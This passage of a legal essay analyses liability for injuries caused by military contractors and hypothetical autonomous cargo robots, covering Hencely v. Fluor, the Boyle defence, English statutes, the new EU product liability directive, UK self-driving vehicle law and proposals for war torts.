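In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the US Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a contractor in a war zone. Fluor, an American company, provided logistics at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The army required its contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, to help the local economy and stabilise the Afghan government. One of Fluor's subcontractors hired Ahmad Nayeb to work in a vehicle yard. The army had screened Nayeb and approved him despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban.

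Base rules required Fluor to escort Nayeb and keep him in constant view whenever he was away from his work site. Instead, Fluor let him sign himself out with another Afghan employee at the end of his shift. Nayeb also borrowed tools he did not need for his job and used them to build a bomb on the base. On Veterans Day 2016 he walked around undetected for nearly an hour, heading towards a race soldiers were holding. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb detonated his vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries that left him permanently disabled. The army's investigation concluded that Fluor's poor supervision was the main contributing factor.

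Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed the case, holding that nobody can sue a contractor in tort over combatant activities in which it works under military command, even if it disobeyed the military's instructions.

On 22 April 2026 the US Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision barred the claim. The exception for combatant activities protects the government's own decisions, and the court would at most extend similar protection to contractors whose conduct could fairly count as the military's own. *Boyle* did not help Fluor because the army had not told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas also rejected the argument that war by itself excludes private claims, citing an 1804 case in which a navy captain had to pay for seizing a Danish ship on orders that exceeded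 the president's authority. The court sent the case back to the lower courts without finding Fluor liable.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. He argued that the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone, so state law has no place in a case like this. Fluor had said that it would blame the military, so a jury might have to judge the decision to let a former Taliban member onto the base. Lawyers could demand secret documents and question commanders under oath. Contractors might start to weigh the military's orders against what a jury could say years later. Lord Mance's dissent in *Smith* rested on a similar worry, and in both cases the majority let the claim proceed, preferring to deal with the problem if it arose.

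Congress could still restore the wider protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists options for Congress, from leaving the matter to the courts to barring all such suits or removing contractors' protection altogether. The law firm Duane Morris' *US Supreme Court Narrows Government Contractor Defense* (2026) advises contractors that their main defence is now records showing they followed instructions.

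### Ordering the robot but not the mistake

Neither case was about an autonomous machine. Suppose the US Army buys 500 cargo robots and one runs over a soldier at dusk because it failed to recognise a person. If the contract set the confidence level at which the software had to stop the robot, and the maker complied, the robot is like the helicopter and the soldier will probably lose. If the contract only required the robot to carry 200 kilograms for 20 kilometres and avoid people, it is like the air conditioner. If the army chose it from a catalogue, it is like the stock helicopter.

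Liability is harder to settle when the contract specifies a success rate. Suppose a robot must recognise people in 99 per cent of tests and achieves 99.5 per cent, but one of its remaining errors kills a soldier. The maker would argue that the robot met a precise specification and that the army knowingly accepted some errors. The soldier's family would reply that the army accepted an error rate without deciding what the errors would be. If nearly all of them happen at dusk because the maker trained the software on daylight pictures, the average hides the effect of a choice that only the maker made.

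The family has the better argument here, but the result depends on which feature it complains about. In *Boyle*, the government had ordered the hatch at issue, though it had not ordered anyone's death. If the army insisted on a cheap camera that sees badly at dusk, the family's complaint about the camera may fail while its complaint about the training pictures succeeds.

Machine learning makes the condition about precise specifications harder for makers to meet. In principle a government can approve the fixed rules of an older system such as Aegis one by one, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that nobody can specify the behaviour of trained software that way. A maker could still show that officials examined the training data and took part in the tests. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1246. Affirmative Defense*, guidance for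 juries, quotes rulings that approval must go beyond "rubber stamping" and involve a real exchange between the government and the maker. So the more carefully the army examines a robot, the stronger the maker's defence may be, while *Feres* still stops the soldier from suing the army.

Government standards for autonomy may also strengthen makers' defences. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), the US Air Force publicly validated its reference architecture for autonomy in February 2026. Such a standard should protect a maker only if it governs the feature that failed.

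The US Supreme Court included the duty to warn so that makers would not hide what they knew, but a maker that never tested its robot at dusk has nothing to disclose about how it performs then. Soldiers would be safer if contracts required such tests, because a maker that skipped them would have broken its instructions, as Fluor did.

*Koohi* is also less secure after *Hencely*. The Ninth Circuit protected the makers of Aegis because nobody owes reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force. Victims' relatives could now argue that the navy decided to fire but did not choose the flaw in the software. They could argue this even more strongly if the weapon had picked the target itself.

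English law has no settled equivalent of *Boyle*. A victim can sue a maker in negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes liability for defective products without proof of fault. The Act excuses a maker if legislation required the defective feature, but a defence contract is not legislation. If an English judge adopted the American reasoning, it would protect makers less than they might hope, because companies increasingly develop military AI with private money before the Ministry of Defence decides what it wants, as Sari and Evans (2026) describe in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*. Systems bought that way look more like the stock helicopter in *Boyle*. A maker can ask the ministry to agree in the contract to cover its losses, in which case the taxpayer pays.

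### When no employee did anything wrong

Under the rule of vicarious liability, a civilian employer in England normally has to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone in the course of the job. The rule applies only if a person has committed a wrong, and a machine cannot commit one. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a pedestrian, the pedestrian can claim from the driver's employer. If a robot knocks the pedestrian down, the pedestrian has to find a careless person, perhaps an engineer at a company the employer has never dealt with. Replacing the driver can therefore leave bystanders with weaker claims even if it reduces accidents.

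Older law fills part of this gap. In *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), bags of sugar fell on a customs officer as he passed a warehouse. The judges held that an accident is itself evidence of negligence if it was caused by something under the defendant's management and would not ordinarily happen if people took care. This rule could reasonably apply to a robot that drives off its marked route and hits a visitor. The employer could still answer that it had maintained the robot properly and could not have known of a fault in the software.

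Workers have a better remedy. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a chip of metal from a badly made tool flew into a worker's eye. The House of Lords held that his employer was not liable, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed that result in the Employers' Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969. If an employer provides defective equipment for its business and the defect is somebody else's fault, the law treats the employer as negligent too. A worker injured by a faulty robot can therefore claim from the employer and leave it to pursue the maker. The worker must still show that someone was at fault, but doesn't have to identify who.

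The 1969 Act also binds the Crown and treats people in its service as employees. Its wording would let a soldier crushed by a defective robot at a base in England claim from the ministry by proving that the maker was careless, without having to prove that the ministry was too. No reported case appears to have applied the Act to an autonomous machine, and combat immunity would presumably defeat a claim arising from battle.

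### The new European directive

The European Union has changed its rules on defective products to account for software. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A robot sold earlier stays under the 1985 directive, so for some years courts may first have to establish when the company sold the machine.

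The injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product and makes a manufacturer responsible for defects that arise from later updates within its control. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects it. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to do so. A worker might argue that this rule covers a robot bought to keep people out of fuel tanks, but the maker would say that the robot's purpose is to clean the tanks.

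The rules on evidence may matter more than the definition of a defect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume the product defective if it refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes that defect or link and the manufacturer has to disprove it. Someone hurt by a robot that mistook a person for a bush would not have to explain how its neural network failed.

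Manufacturers can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back into service can also become liable as its manufacturer. An army workshop that retrains a robot's software might become liable in this way without realising it. The directive does not expressly exclude military equipment, though its test of the safety that people are entitled to expect suits a cargo robot much better than a weapon.

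Great Britain did not adopt the directive. Its 1987 Act follows the 1985 version, and lawyers disagree about whether software on its own counts as a product under the Act. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

### A company that answers for the driving

Britain has gone further for self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. If the way the car drives itself breaks the law, the person in the driving seat does not commit a driving offence. If nobody aboard could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act's safety principles must be written with the aim of making vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company commits an offence if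 it withholds or falsifies safety information. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

The victim's compensation comes from a different statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When a car that is driving itself causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. If the vehicle is in the Crown's service and does not need insurance, the owner pays instead. If an authorised self-driving truck run by the ministry hit a pedestrian on a public road in Britain, the pedestrian could claim from the ministry without proving that anyone had been careless.

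If military robots had a rule like the one for cars, victims would not have to find a careless engineer. The rule would need changes, because a company can hardly answer for a robot that an enemy has jammed or a brigade has rebuilt. The contract could make the maker responsible within stated conditions and the ministry responsible outside them. But a contract settles only how those two share the cost, so victims would need a statute that gave them a right to claim from at least one of them. The test of a careful driver would also be hard to apply on a road under drone attack, where careful drivers may go through a village much faster than usual.

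### Harm abroad

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes that the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have clearly reaffirmed this for AI. Using a machine changes little, because a person in the armed forces decided to deploy it. Sari and Evans add that a company's conduct counts as Britain's own if the company acts on British instructions or under British direction or control. Otherwise, the law of armed conflict places few duties on private designers. For example, a company that develops a weapon on its own does not have to carry out an Article 36 review.

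This helps civilians less than it seems to. The state has to pay reparations only if it broke the law, and an honest and reasonable mistake about a target usually does not break the law of armed conflict. The claim also normally belongs to the victim's state, which might choose not to pursue it. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, relatives who sued for themselves in *Koohi* lost. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian dead.

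Courts can try people who deliberately attack civilians, and states must make reparations for unlawful acts, but *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) points out that nobody is liable for lawful, unintended harm, however many civilians suffer it. Crootof, an American law professor, proposes an international system to fill this gap. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) argues that one-off bodies such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine help only the victims of conflicts that attract enough political support. The proposal, summarized on the blog Private Law Theory, compares international tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds and domestic courts as places to bring a claim.

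States would have to agree to pay for harm from lawful conduct, and those that fight most often have the least reason to agree. The Ninth Circuit's point about innocent victims also counts against any system that compensates only people hurt by machines. Crootof's answer is to cover all civilians harmed in armed conflict, which is fairer but much more expensive.

War torts would also change what an army owes its own drivers. In the supply road example, robots cost £2.1 million a year and prevented drivers' deaths valued at £3 million. If the army also had to pay £2 million for the villager killed every two years, the robots would cost it £3.1 million a year, and under the Hand formula sending drivers would no longer be negligent. A judge should arguably count the villagers anyway, but at present the army doesn't have to pay for their deaths. If it did, it would have a financial reason to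 route the robots around the village.

### One malfunction, three victims

Suppose that on a future British operation outside Europe, an autonomous cargo robot arrives at a distribution point at dusk, mistakes three people for bushes and drives into them. They are a soldier unloading supplies, a villager walking past, and a mechanic whose employer, a British company, provides and runs the robots for the ministry. The robot's British maker had trained the software only on daylight pictures, and the ministry's testers had skipped the dusk trials. No court has decided such a case, so the entries in the table are inferences from the rules above.

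| Injured person | Claim against the state or employer | Claim against the maker | Payment without proof of fault | If the forces and companies were American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | Ministry: negligence in testing, or the 1969 Act because the maker was at fault | Negligence, or the 1987 Act if English law applies | Armed Forces Compensation Scheme | No claim against the government (*Feres*); claim against the maker, subject to *Boyle* |
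| Villager | Ministry: negligence, normally under local law; Human Rights Act if the UK had jurisdiction there | Negligence or product liability, normally under local law | None by right; the ministry may choose to pay | Army may pay under the Foreign Claims Act unless the harm arose from combat; claim against the maker, subject to *Boyle* |
| Mechanic | Employer: the 1969 Act; ministry: negligence in testing | Negligence, or the 1987 Act if English law applies | Whatever insurance the employer provides | Defense Base Act benefits instead of a claim against the employer; claim against the maker, subject to *Boyle* |

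The ministry would try to defeat all three claims against it by arguing that the distribution point was part of active operations. It would have a good chance if drones were overhead and a much worse one if the nearest fighting was 50 kilometres away. The mechanic's claim against the employer is probably the safest in the table, because combat immunity protects the armed forces and no English court seems to have extended it to a private company. The villager has the fewest practical options, even though the ministry's negligence is the same in every row. Whoever brings that claim has to find a lawyer in another country, prove the local law to an English judge and obtain the robot's logs from the ministry.

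The villager would be far better off if the accident had happened during a training exercise in Estonia, where British troops are stationed. Under NATO's 1951 Status of Forces Agreement, the Estonian authorities would handle the claim as if their own army had caused the injury, and Britain would normally repay three-quarters of the cost. If the maker had put the robot on the market after 9 December 2026, the villager could also use the new directive to claim against the maker. In a war, the NATO claims procedure no longer applies to war damage.
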